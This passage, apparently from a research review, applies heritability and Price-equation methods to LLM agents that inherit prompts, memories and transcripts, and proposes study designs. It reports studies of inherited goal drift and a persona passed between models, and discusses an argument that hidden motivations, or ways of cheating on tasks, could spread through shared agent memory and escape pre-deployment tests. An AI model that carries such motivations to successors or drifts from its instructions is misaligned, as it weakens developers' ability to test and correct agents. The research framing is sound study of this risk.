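slope = (V_G + bV_E) / (V_G + V_E).

With V_G at 0.3 and V_E at 0.7, the slope is 0.30 if b is 0 and 0.65 if b is 0.5. If a parent scored 8 points above the mean, its offspring would score 2.4 points above the mean in the first case and 5.2 in the second. The correlation rises less than the slope because the offspring vary more than their parents. The offspring's variance is V_G + b²V_E + V_E, or 1.175, and the parents' is 1, so the correlation is 0.65 / √1.175, or about 0.60.

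The additional 0.175 is variance between configurations. If later generations copy all inherited notes and add their own in the same way, V_G grows by that amount each time, from 0.3 to 2.05 after ten generations without selection. Execution noise supplies new variants, as mutation does, so selection can work even in a population that starts with identical agents. V_G starts at zero in that population, so the slope equals b. With b at 0.5, copies of the best performer keep half of its lucky advantage instead of none.

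An agent can pass on only some kinds of luck in this way. An agent that hit on a good search term can record it, but one that did well because a server was fast has nothing useful to write down. The fraction b can also be negative. If an agent that deleted a protected file notes that it must never do so again, its successors may be more careful than other agents. With b at −0.43, the inherited luck cancels V_G and the slope is about zero, even though every offspring inherits its parent's prompt and a lesson from its parent's run.

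### Two channels of inheritance

Day and Bonduriansky (2011) give a more general account in *A Unified Approach to the Evolutionary Consequences of Genetic and Nongenetic Inheritance*. They use a version of the Price equation to follow a genetic component, g, and a nongenetic component, h, which can be anything else that parents pass on, such as nutrients, chemical marks on DNA or learned behaviour. For an agent, g could stand for a prompt that software copies and h for the contents of its memory.

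In their example of pure noise, each individual acquires h afresh, which corresponds to b = 0. Their example of maternal effects is the closest to a positive b. In that example, the offspring's h is on average a fixed fraction of the mother's whole trait, g + h, so the mother's genes affect her offspring both through the copied genes and through her trait. A chance deviation also fades over the generations, whereas in the b model, whatever has entered the configuration stays there. If the fraction is 0.9, less than half of the deviation remains after seven generations.

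In both examples, selection favours a trait value of 5, and the population average reaches it. With pure noise that adds 1 on average, genes supply the other 4. With maternal effects at 0.9, genes supply only 0.5 and nongenetic inheritance supplies 4.5. Two populations of agents could likewise behave the same on average while one depends almost entirely on its memories and would lose the behaviour if a developer cleared them.

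The two components can also change at different speeds. In another of the models, offspring can inherit their parent's RNA directly instead of making their own from their genes. When 95% of offspring did so, a favoured trait became common well before the gene for it did. A developer who compared only the prompts of successive generations would miss a similar change in agents' memories.

### What survives in a note

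The size of b depends on what agents write down and how much of it later agents keep. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied the related question of how much of what an agent has learned reaches its successors. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, such as the order in which the agent must operate dials and buttons. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 0.6% of games without help and in 95.8% when it had the rules stated in at most 300 characters.

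A single agent then played eight games and kept its full history. In a chain of eight agents, each agent played one game and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, which lost 19% to 48% of what the single agent gained from its history, depending on the model. After eight generations, the chain performed as well as the single agent had after about four games.

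A chain of agents did as well as the single agent when each member received the complete record, so changing the agent did not cause the loss. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could read the record of every earlier game, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which repeated summarising distorts and intensifies a user's stated preference.

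Liu's chains lost a good deal of knowledge when agents rewrote the memory they passed on. This limits a claim in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that agents' memories pass to offspring "without recombination or dilution", so that privacy risks accumulate over generations. The claim is reasonable when software copies a memory whole. The losses do not give a value for b, because Liu measured knowledge of fixed rules, not chance differences in behaviour. They were also uneven, and a memory can preserve something accidental better than a sound conclusion. In one example, the notes in the chain collected guesses about what had ended a game, but never included the actual rule, which takes several games to work out.

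### Errors that return after deletion

A bad note can also produce others like it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a faulty run from its memory, repeats the fault and stores the new run as another example. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, extend this to rules that agents infer from their runs. A mistaken rule affects how the agent acts, the agent stores a record of those actions, and it may later infer the same rule from that record. Deleting the first rule leaves the records and the rules derived from them in memory.

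To look for this pattern, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. They counted a stored rule as a parent of a new rule if the agent had the stored rule in view during the runs from which it inferred the new one. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than rules without one, by up to 55 percentage points.

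As in the constructed example, this difference is the slope, so 0.55 looks like high heritability. But the agent may retrieve both parent and offspring on the same difficult tasks, which would get both flagged even if neither did any harm. Wang and colleagues also lack the number of rules in each group, and they call the result descriptive. In a separate test on 30 tasks, the agent succeeded on 40% with useful rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with deliberately wrong rules. It therefore solved about one task fewer with the wrong rules than with none.

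There is better evidence that storing inferred rules can do more harm than good. In four comparisons, agents that inferred guidance for each task and then discarded it had success rates 3 to 28 percentage points higher than agents that stored it for later use. The agents that discarded guidance still kept records of their runs, so errors could return through those records.

### Continuing another agent's work

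An agent may also inherit a transcript, the record of what another agent said and did. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models from 2024 and 2025 managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages during the run pressed them to favour low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, but the newer models hardly drifted. When the newer models continued from the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, several carried on in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to its instructions across versions of the experiment.

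A transcript could outweigh the system prompt. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals, though Claude usually switched when it reasoned first.

The successors also inherited the fund itself. In one version, many models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the models to use the whole budget, but it may be closer to inheriting a parent's circumstances than its disposition. In the test with the drifting run, every successor received the same transcript, so the results show that a transcript can change behaviour, but not how much the offspring of different parents would differ.

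### A persona passed to other models

A persona, a consistent character that a model takes on, can pass between models with different weights. In an experiment posted online, researchers trained GPT-4o until it readily adopted an "awakened" persona shared on the internet, which describes itself as a process of becoming. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, this parent then described what a successor should keep. The researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on conversations that fitted the description. The parent's answers in these conversations were sampled, so their chance features could have entered the offspring's weights, but nobody tested this.

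One measure of resemblance was how highly each model rated the persona. Without a persona prompt, the models rated seven descriptions of what they might be on a scale from −2 to +2, and the researchers subtracted the average of the other six ratings from the persona's rating. The score was −1.08 for ordinary GPT-4o, +0.88 for the parent and +1.38 for its GPT-4o offspring. Llama's score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42.

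The other measure was whether the parent could recognise its own answers. For each of 50 questions, it saw one of its answers and one from another source, and had to pick its own. The parent always had the persona prompt.

| Source of the other answers | Parent picked its own |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o, no persona prompt | 100% |
| GPT-4o offspring, no persona prompt | 98% |
| GPT-4o offspring, with the prompt | 58% |
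| Llama offspring, with the prompt | 52% |
| The parent itself | 52% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, with the prompt | 22% |

The researchers conclude that the offspring was faithful enough that the parent struggled to tell it from itself. But the offspring passed only when it had the persona prompt, and ordinary GPT-4o with that prompt seemed more genuine to the parent than its own answers. The prompt may therefore account for most of the resemblance in this test. The first measure is better evidence that training passed something on, although it concerns a stated preference and rests on four trials per model.

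A score near 50% also does not establish similar behaviour. With 50 questions, a result of 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 71%. A judge can also notice differences and misread them, and if it does this on half of the questions, it will score 50% however large the differences are. The 22% shows that the parent misread differences with ordinary GPT-4o, and under an earlier wording of the instructions the parent preferred Llama's answers to its own 74% of the time.

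Even a perfect judge would struggle to tell two agents apart by a rare behaviour. Suppose one agent misbehaves in 2% of runs and another in 10%, and the judge sees one run of each and has to identify which is which. In 88% of cases, either both runs show misbehaviour or neither does, so the judge must guess. Overall, it would be right only 54% of the time, even though one agent misbehaves five times as often as the other.

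### The argument about shared memory

Some AI safety researchers worry that motivations could spread between deployed agents in a similar way. In one version of the argument, published as an online essay, a model seems well behaved but in a few situations acts on a motivation its developer would not want. In one of those situations, it writes a note into a memory that many other agents read. The note makes some of those agents more inclined to act on the same motivation, and they write further notes. Motivations that involve influencing later agents would spread more easily, because agents with them would write such notes on purpose. Tests before deployment could miss the problem, because the motivation is rare then and developers cannot easily reproduce months of accumulated notes.

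A motivation spreads if each note expressing it leads to more than one new note like it on average. Suppose agents read a note 50 times before it drops out of the memory. If each reading has a 1% chance of producing a new note, each note leads to half a new one on average and the motivation dies out. At 3%, each leads to 1.5 and the motivation spreads. No one has measured these chances. Menon and colleagues show that inherited text can alter what an agent does, and Wang and colleagues found that mistaken rules were associated with later mistaken rules. Neither result shows that an agent adopts a motivation it reads about and then passes it on.

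In the discussion of the essay, one critic argued that selection among written memories is probably weaker than selection in training, and less likely to favour dangerous motivations. If training did not produce a model that schemes, notes are unlikely to do so, because the weights stay the same and few texts would make a model scheme. The critic expected notes to spread sloppy work or ways of cheating on tasks instead. Selection for long-term scheming would also be slow, because each round would have to last long enough for the scheme to succeed.

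The essay's author replied that a deployed agent has more reason than a model in training to think about its successors, because its work continues and later agents can affect it. Another participant pointed out that a dangerous motivation would have more chances to appear among many separately adapted agents, and could then spread from one to the others. These are also arguments rather than observations. The author called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example when the essay appeared.

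The essay also notes that a developer can always return an agent to its initial state. Clearing the whole memory would remove the inherited notes, along with everything useful that the agents had learned. Deleting only the note that started the problem would leave any notes that agents had already written after reading it.

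## Comparing the cases and measuring heritability in agents

Researchers have passed prompts, genomes, weights and memories between language models, but hardly any have compared the behaviour of offspring with that of their own parents.

| Study | What offspring received | Where variation arose | Trait measured | Selection | Estimate of parent-offspring resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' strategies and scores | New agents wrote their own strategies | Generosity, resources | Yes | None |
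| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompt | A model rewrote the prompt | Accuracy, token use | In two of three conditions | None |
| Chong and colleagues | One parent's prompt, with material from another's replies | Merging by a model or software | Negotiating moves, game score | Only in the 40-generation runs | Movement towards one parent, no slope |
| Corpas | Genome that sets trait scores | Software recombined and mutated genes | Trait scores | Yes | None for behaviour |
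| Gurkan and colleagues | Short program | A model rewrote the program | Number of different programs | No | None |
| Hintze, text as genome | Text that builds the next model | Sampling errors | Exact copies, game score | Yes | Share of exact copies |
| Hintze, weights as genome | Model weights | Random changes to weights | Game accuracy | Yes | None |
| Hintze, teaching | Genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Sampling errors | Test scores | No | Share of knowledge kept, one parent |
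| Liu | Note of 300 characters | Each agent wrote a new note | Progress in a game | No | None |
| Menon and colleagues | Transcript of a run | The earlier agent's run | Keeping to a goal | No | None, since all successors had one parent |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules in a memory | An agent inferred rules from its runs | Success when using a rule | No | Yes, for rules, but related rules may share hard tasks |

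Across the experiments, selection can change behaviour even when copying is inexact, as long as copies keep some of what set their parents apart. The experiments differ most in whether anything a parent produces during a run reaches its offspring. In the market experiment nothing did, because the rewriting model received only the parent's prompt. With notes, transcripts and Hintze's text genomes, offspring inherited some of the parent's sampled output, so the effects of a chance event could last for generations.

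None of the studies estimated the slope of offspring behaviour on parent behaviour across a population of agents, but the market experiment's records would allow a rough estimate.

The most careful test of inheritance used simulated robots instead of language models. In *Machine Zygote*, Saad Saoud (2026) crossed four founders in every combination of mother and father and measured 640 offspring before they could learn anything. Each parent's identity affected five of six traits, including speed and gait. Saad Saoud then remade 60 offspring, replacing one parent but keeping all random events, including mutations, the same. Replacing the mother changed gait frequency by 2.2 standard deviations more than keeping the mother and drawing new mutations did. This showed that parents caused the differences, which cannot be established from the slope of offspring traits against parent traits alone.

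### Choosing a trait

Suppose a developer wants to know whether caution survives when a model rewrites system prompts. They could measure caution as the share of runs in which an agent asks before deleting or overwriting a file.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) defines traits as tendencies that recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another. It derives them from records of what agents did and said rather than from questionnaires, whose answers are only weakly linked to actions. But its profiles compare agents built on different models, so these traits may vary little among agents that share a model.

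A very stable trait can be useless for a heritability study. In one task set by Wiedmann and colleagues, agents could answer astronomy questions themselves or use a specialist model that was worse at them. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs. With so little variation between configurations, nobody could estimate the heritability of this choice. A pilot with about twenty prompts would reveal the problem before the main study.

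### Running each configuration repeatedly

The developer collects 150 prompts from the population of interest and runs each one 40 times, twice on each of 20 tasks. The repeated runs measure execution noise, and the variety of tasks makes the result more general.

For a fixed number of runs, more tasks are usually better than more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each, if the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. This standard error is for an estimate of one agent's average over all possible tasks. When every agent does the same tasks, the general difficulty of a task cancels out of comparisons between agents, but a variety of tasks still helps because a prompt may suit some tasks better than others.

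To estimate repeatability, the developer needs V_G and V_E, the variances between and within configurations. The variance of the configurations' averages is too high an estimate of V_G because it includes leftover noise of V_E / n, where n is the number of runs. Hence

V_G = variance of the averages − V_E / n.

Mustahsan and colleagues omit this correction from their formula for tasks. The omission hardly matters with the 64 runs per question they mostly used, but with five runs, a population of identical agents would appear to have a repeatability of 1/6. Their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex ones.

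The developer also needs a rule for runs that fail. Wiedmann and colleagues gave no score to runs that did not finish in time, and between 62% and 95% of runs finished, depending on the task. If a prompt makes agents give up on hard cases, the average over the remaining runs will overstate how well they perform. Mustahsan and colleagues instead counted timeouts as wrong answers. In the study of caution, if a run ends before the agent reaches the file, the developer can't tell whether the agent would have asked, and so should report the share of such runs for each prompt.

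Suppose the prompts' true rates of asking have a standard deviation of 0.15, so V_G is 0.0225, and suppose V_E is 0.1875. The repeatability of a single run is then 0.11, and averaging 40 runs raises it to 0.83.

### Making and testing offspring

Each parent prompt gets two offspring, an exact copy made by software and a rewrite made by a model. The copy is a control, because its behaviour can differ from its parent's only through execution noise and circumstances. With 40 runs for each parent and offspring, the study needs 18,000 runs, about as many as the 18,240 that Wiedmann and colleagues released.

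Parents and offspring should do the same tasks, and those tasks should not appear in the prompts or be available to the rewriting model. Liu's game worlds show how to make suitable tasks. Each world has 16 versions with the same hidden rules but different layouts and starting values, and a sequence of moves that solves one version solves another at most 5% of the time. An agent therefore gains almost nothing from inheriting its parent's moves alone, but it can do well if it inherits the rules.

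Some of the resemblance may still be specific to the chosen tasks. The developer can check by comparing parents' scores on ten tasks with offspring's scores on the other ten. If the slope is much lower than when both are scored on the same ten, part of what offspring inherit is a response to particular tasks rather than a general tendency to be cautious.

All the runs should take place in random order, so that a slow server or a change to a tool doesn't affect the parents more than the offspring.

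### Fitting the slope

The developer now plots offspring against parents and fits one line for exact copies and another for rewritten ones. If rewriting preserves 70% of each prompt's distance from the average, the expected slopes are 0.83 for exact copies and 0.58 for rewritten ones. With 150 families, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.74 to 0.92 and 0.45 to 0.71, respectively.

These intervals assume that the families are unrelated. Related agents provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, so Pilgrim and colleagues used whole runs of the market as their unit of analysis, ten per condition, instead of hundreds of agents. Chong and colleagues treated their sixteen pairs of parents as separate observations, but the pairs included only eleven different donors, so their bounds may be somewhat too narrow.

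If a study includes several generations, the developer should group the agents by founding lineage when calculating the interval. One way is to draw whole lineages at random with replacement, refit the slope, and repeat a few thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the slopes.

Subtracting each lineage's average from its members' scores would be a mistake. Under exact copying, every member of a lineage has the same configuration, so the subtraction removes all the inherited variation, and the slope would fall to about zero even though every copy was perfect.

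### Separating noise from copying error

Execution noise lowers both slopes, but copying error lowers only the one for rewritten prompts. Write λ for the fraction of a configuration's deviation from the average that persists through one act of copying. (The symbol stood for the share of neutral mutations in the discussion of error thresholds.) Then

λ = slope for rewritten copies / slope for exact copies,

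which is 0.58 / 0.83, or 0.70, in the example. Economists have a similar problem when they have only a noisy record of parents' income. According to Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, they can correct for the noise with another characteristic that predicts income, such as education. The result depends on the characteristic chosen, because education and luck pass to children at different rates. Fresh runs of an exact copy avoid this difficulty, because they measure the same configuration.

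The slope for exact copies should also match the repeatability of the parents' averages. If it is higher, parents and offspring probably share circumstances that other families do not. The slope would also be higher if the copies inherited memories of their parents' chance outcomes.

The difference between the averages of rewritten and exact copies measures transmission bias, as the neutral and zero-dose controls did in earlier experiments.

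An agent with a memory has more than one part that might carry the trait, and swapping parts between agents can show which one does. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a swap in a simulated society. One agent kept its persona prompt but received another agent's memory and conversation history, while the other 49 agents were unchanged. Over the next 24 hours, its behaviour followed the memory and history instead of the persona. One of the two agents had fallen silent before the swap, so the trait that passed with its memory was silence, a much cruder trait than a degree of caution. The swap also cannot separate the effects of memory and history, because it moved both together.

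A study can also measure the inherited content directly. Liu checked notes against a list of each world's rules for the ten worlds where the chain of agents lost most. With one model, ordinary notes contained 24% of the rules, and notes whose writers could consult the full record contained 47%. This kind of measure can show whether a trait disappeared because the text lost an instruction or because the agent ignored one that was still there.

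### Rare yes-or-no traits

Single runs are an inefficient way to study rare behaviour. In the constructed example, where agents misbehave in 2% or 10% of runs, the slope for single runs is 0.028. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that slope from zero, a study would need about 10,000 parent-offspring pairs, or 20,000 runs. With 100 runs per agent, fewer than 20 pairs, or under 4,000 runs, would be enough.

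Even 100 runs may be too few if the behaviour never occurs in them. An agent with no lapses in 100 runs could still lapse in up to about 3% of runs, at 95% confidence. The developer should therefore report the number of lapses and runs for every configuration, as well as the slope.

Another option is to test agents in situations that make the behaviour more common. Geneticists often analyse yes-or-no traits by assuming a hidden continuous quantity, called liability, and a threshold above which the trait appears. An agent's liability would be its inclination to misbehave, which varies from run to run around the agent's average. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1, misbehaviour rates of 2% and 10% correspond to averages 2.05 and 1.28 below the threshold. The two prompts differ by 0.77, so V_G = (0.77 / 2)² = 0.149, and repeatability on the liability scale is 0.149 / 1.149 = 0.13.

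Suppose a more tempting situation raises the liability of both prompts by 1.5. The rates become 29% and 59%, and the heritability of a single yes-or-no score rises from 0.03 to 0.09, although the difference in liability is the same. The liability scale is therefore better for comparing situations in which misbehaviour is more or less common, while the yes-or-no scale is the right one for predicting the result of selecting agents by a single run. This approach assumes that temptation affects both prompts equally. If one prompt forbids the tempting action, the ranking of prompts could reverse, so the developer should also run a few prompts many times in the ordinary situation to check the ranking.

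Some traits have a yes-or-no part and a part that varies by degree. For example, a developer could record whether an agent deletes any files and, if so, how many. The two parts may have different heritabilities.

### Following several generations

Records of deployed agents often contain only one run per configuration, so the developer cannot estimate repeatability. A second generation can then separate noise from copying error. Suppose a fraction λ of each configuration's deviation persists in every generation, and copying adds enough new variation to keep the spread of the population constant. The covariance between agents k generations apart is λ^k × V_G, and dividing it by the total variance gives

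correlation = h²λ^k,

where h² is the heritability that exact copying would produce.

| Generations apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying, h² = 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% persists, h² = 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Exactly copied prompt and a memory that loses half | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Data on parents and offspring alone cannot distinguish the three cases. In the second case, dividing the two-generation correlation by the one-generation correlation gives λ, and dividing the one-generation correlation, 0.36, by λ gives h². Del Pizzo and colleagues describe the equivalent of exact copying for family income. If half the variation in income passes on perfectly and the other half is pure chance, relatives in one line of descent have a correlation of 0.5 however many generations separate them. Squaring the parent-child correlation to predict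 the grandparent-grandchild correlation would give 0.25, half the true value.

The test needs a lot of data because 0.36 and 0.32 are close. By a standard approximation, with one run per agent, it would take about 6,500 independent lines of grandparent, parent and grandchild to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Averaging 15 runs per agent would reduce this to about 160. With one run per agent, comparing the first generation with the tenth instead of the second would take about 240 lines. A model can rewrite a prompt ten times in minutes, and the developer doesn't have to test the generations in between.

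The last row of the table shows why two generations may not be enough. The prompt accounts for 0.20 of the total variance and the memory for 0.32. The memory's contribution soon fades, so the correlation falls quickly at first and then levels off at 0.20. Del Pizzo and colleagues report a similar pattern in families, where resemblance declines more slowly with distance, and attribute it to characteristics that persist at different rates.

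Slow decline has other possible causes. Grandparents may influence grandchildren directly, and an agent's memory may still contain notes from its grandparent. One way to test for this influence is to delete the grandparent's notes from randomly chosen offspring and compare their behaviour with that of the others. This is better than adding the grandparent's score to the regression, because a parent's score is noisy, so the grandparent's score helps to predict the offspring's even when there is no direct influence.

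If copying shrinks the population's spread over time, the developer should use the slope from regressing descendants on their original ancestors, because it still follows the formula and the correlation no longer does.

### Shared tasks, users and model versions

Parents and offspring in the same service often work for the same customers. Suppose inherited configurations account for 0.2 of the variance in caution, differences between customers for another 0.2, and noise for the rest. If offspring keep their parents' customers, the slope of offspring caution on parent caution is 0.4, twice the inherited share.

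Animal researchers deal with this problem by giving some newborns to unrelated foster parents. Similarly, a developer can assign some offspring to new customers at random. The slope for these offspring should be 0.2, and the difference between it and the slope for the other offspring measures the effect of shared customers. Giving all agents the same test tasks solves the problem for tasks, because relatives' tasks are then no more alike than those of other agents.

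An update to the underlying model can raise or lower the slope. If the developer tests all the parents before the update and all the offspring after it, a general change in behaviour will look like transmission bias. If the new model also responds differently to the prompts, the slope will fall even if the copying was exact. The slope can be too high if some families ran entirely on the old model and others entirely on the new one. Pilgrim and colleagues chose an Anthropic model that the company says will stay the same for its lifetime. Without such a guarantee, the developer should retest parents alongside their offspring.

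### When one slope is not enough

A straight line may be a poor fit for the relation between parents and offspring. *The Place of Development in Mathematical Evolutionary Theory* (Rice, 2011) lists curved relations in several animals, including for body weight in mice and milk yield in cattle. In fruit flies, selecting for higher values of a trait has produced a response of a different size than selecting for lower values, and the ratio of response to selection can depend on the strength of selection.

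A finely tuned prompt might lose more through rewriting than a poor one. Suppose equal numbers of prompts score 20 points below the average, at the average and 20 points above it, and their rewritten copies score −18, 0 and +6 relative to that same average. The slope of the copies' scores against their parents' is 0.6, and without selection the copies average −4. The breeder's equation predicts that choosing only the best or only the worst parents will move the copies' average by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. Choosing the best raises it by 10, to +6, and choosing the worst lowers it by 14, to −18.

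Rice's remedy is to add curved terms constructed so that they leave the slope unchanged. With Z as the parent's distance from the average, the equation for these prompts is

expected offspring = −4 + 0.6Z − 0.015(Z² − 266.7),

where 266.7 is the variance of the parents. The last coefficient measures the bend, and it would be zero if a straight line fitted. If the parents' scores are skewed, the curved term needs a further correction, and the response to selection then depends on the skew as well as on the slope.

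Heritability can also change with the environment. In Rice's example, a population encounters two environments equally often, each favouring a very different value of a trait. If heritability is 0.5 in both, the population settles at an intermediate value that does moderately well in each. If it is 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other, the population becomes well adapted to the environment with higher heritability and poorly adapted to the other. Average heritability is 0.5 in both cases, so a study that pooled the environments would miss the difference. The changes in heritability affect the expected outcome because they coincide with changes in what selection favours, whereas purely random changes would not.

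The same could happen to agents if a developer selected them partly on coding tasks, where short answers scored best, and partly on customer support, where long answers did. If answer length were more heritable on coding tasks, the agents' answers would tend to become too short for customers. The developer should therefore estimate a slope for each kind of task as well as an overall one.

Other parts of the configuration can matter as much as the task. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments, more time raised the average score of agents running on the largest model but lowered it on the two smaller ones. In a further test, time had the largest effect of any setting with Claude Sonnet 5 but only the third largest with another model. A heritability estimate from one model may therefore not hold for another.

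### The population behind an estimate

The choice of founders strongly affects how much variation is attributed to parentage. Saad Saoud made the four founders deliberately different and found that parentage accounted for 36% to 53% of the variance in five traits, but cautions that these figures are not heritabilities, partly because four chosen founders are not a sample from a breeding population and because the effect of one parent often depended on the other. Similarly, a developer who tested only extreme prompts, such as "always ask" and "never ask", would find caution far more heritable than it is among the prompts people use.

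Even similar starting points can lead to different amounts of variation. Hintze applied the same selection rule to the lineage with the story and the lineage with the 100 facts. In the story lineage, the computation needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. In the facts lineage, only one of 601 tested children developed a different model, and selection produced no improvement. An estimate from one lineage would have been of little use for predicting the other.

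Some simulations contain a number called heritability that nobody estimated. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, model how a hierarchy forms among simple software agents, which are not language models. They set a "heritability coefficient" h to 0.9 and calculate an offspring's capability as

h × (stronger parent) + (1 − h) × (average of both parents),

with occasional random mutations. If the parents have capabilities of 100 and 120, the offspring starts at 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 110 = 119.

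The formula amounts to the parents' average plus h times half the difference between the parents. If parents pair at random and capability is normally distributed, that difference is unrelated to the average, so the slope of offspring on the parents' average is 1 for every value of h. The coefficient h therefore sets a transmission bias, not the slope. At 0.9, offspring exceed their parents' average by about half a standard deviation per generation, before any selection.
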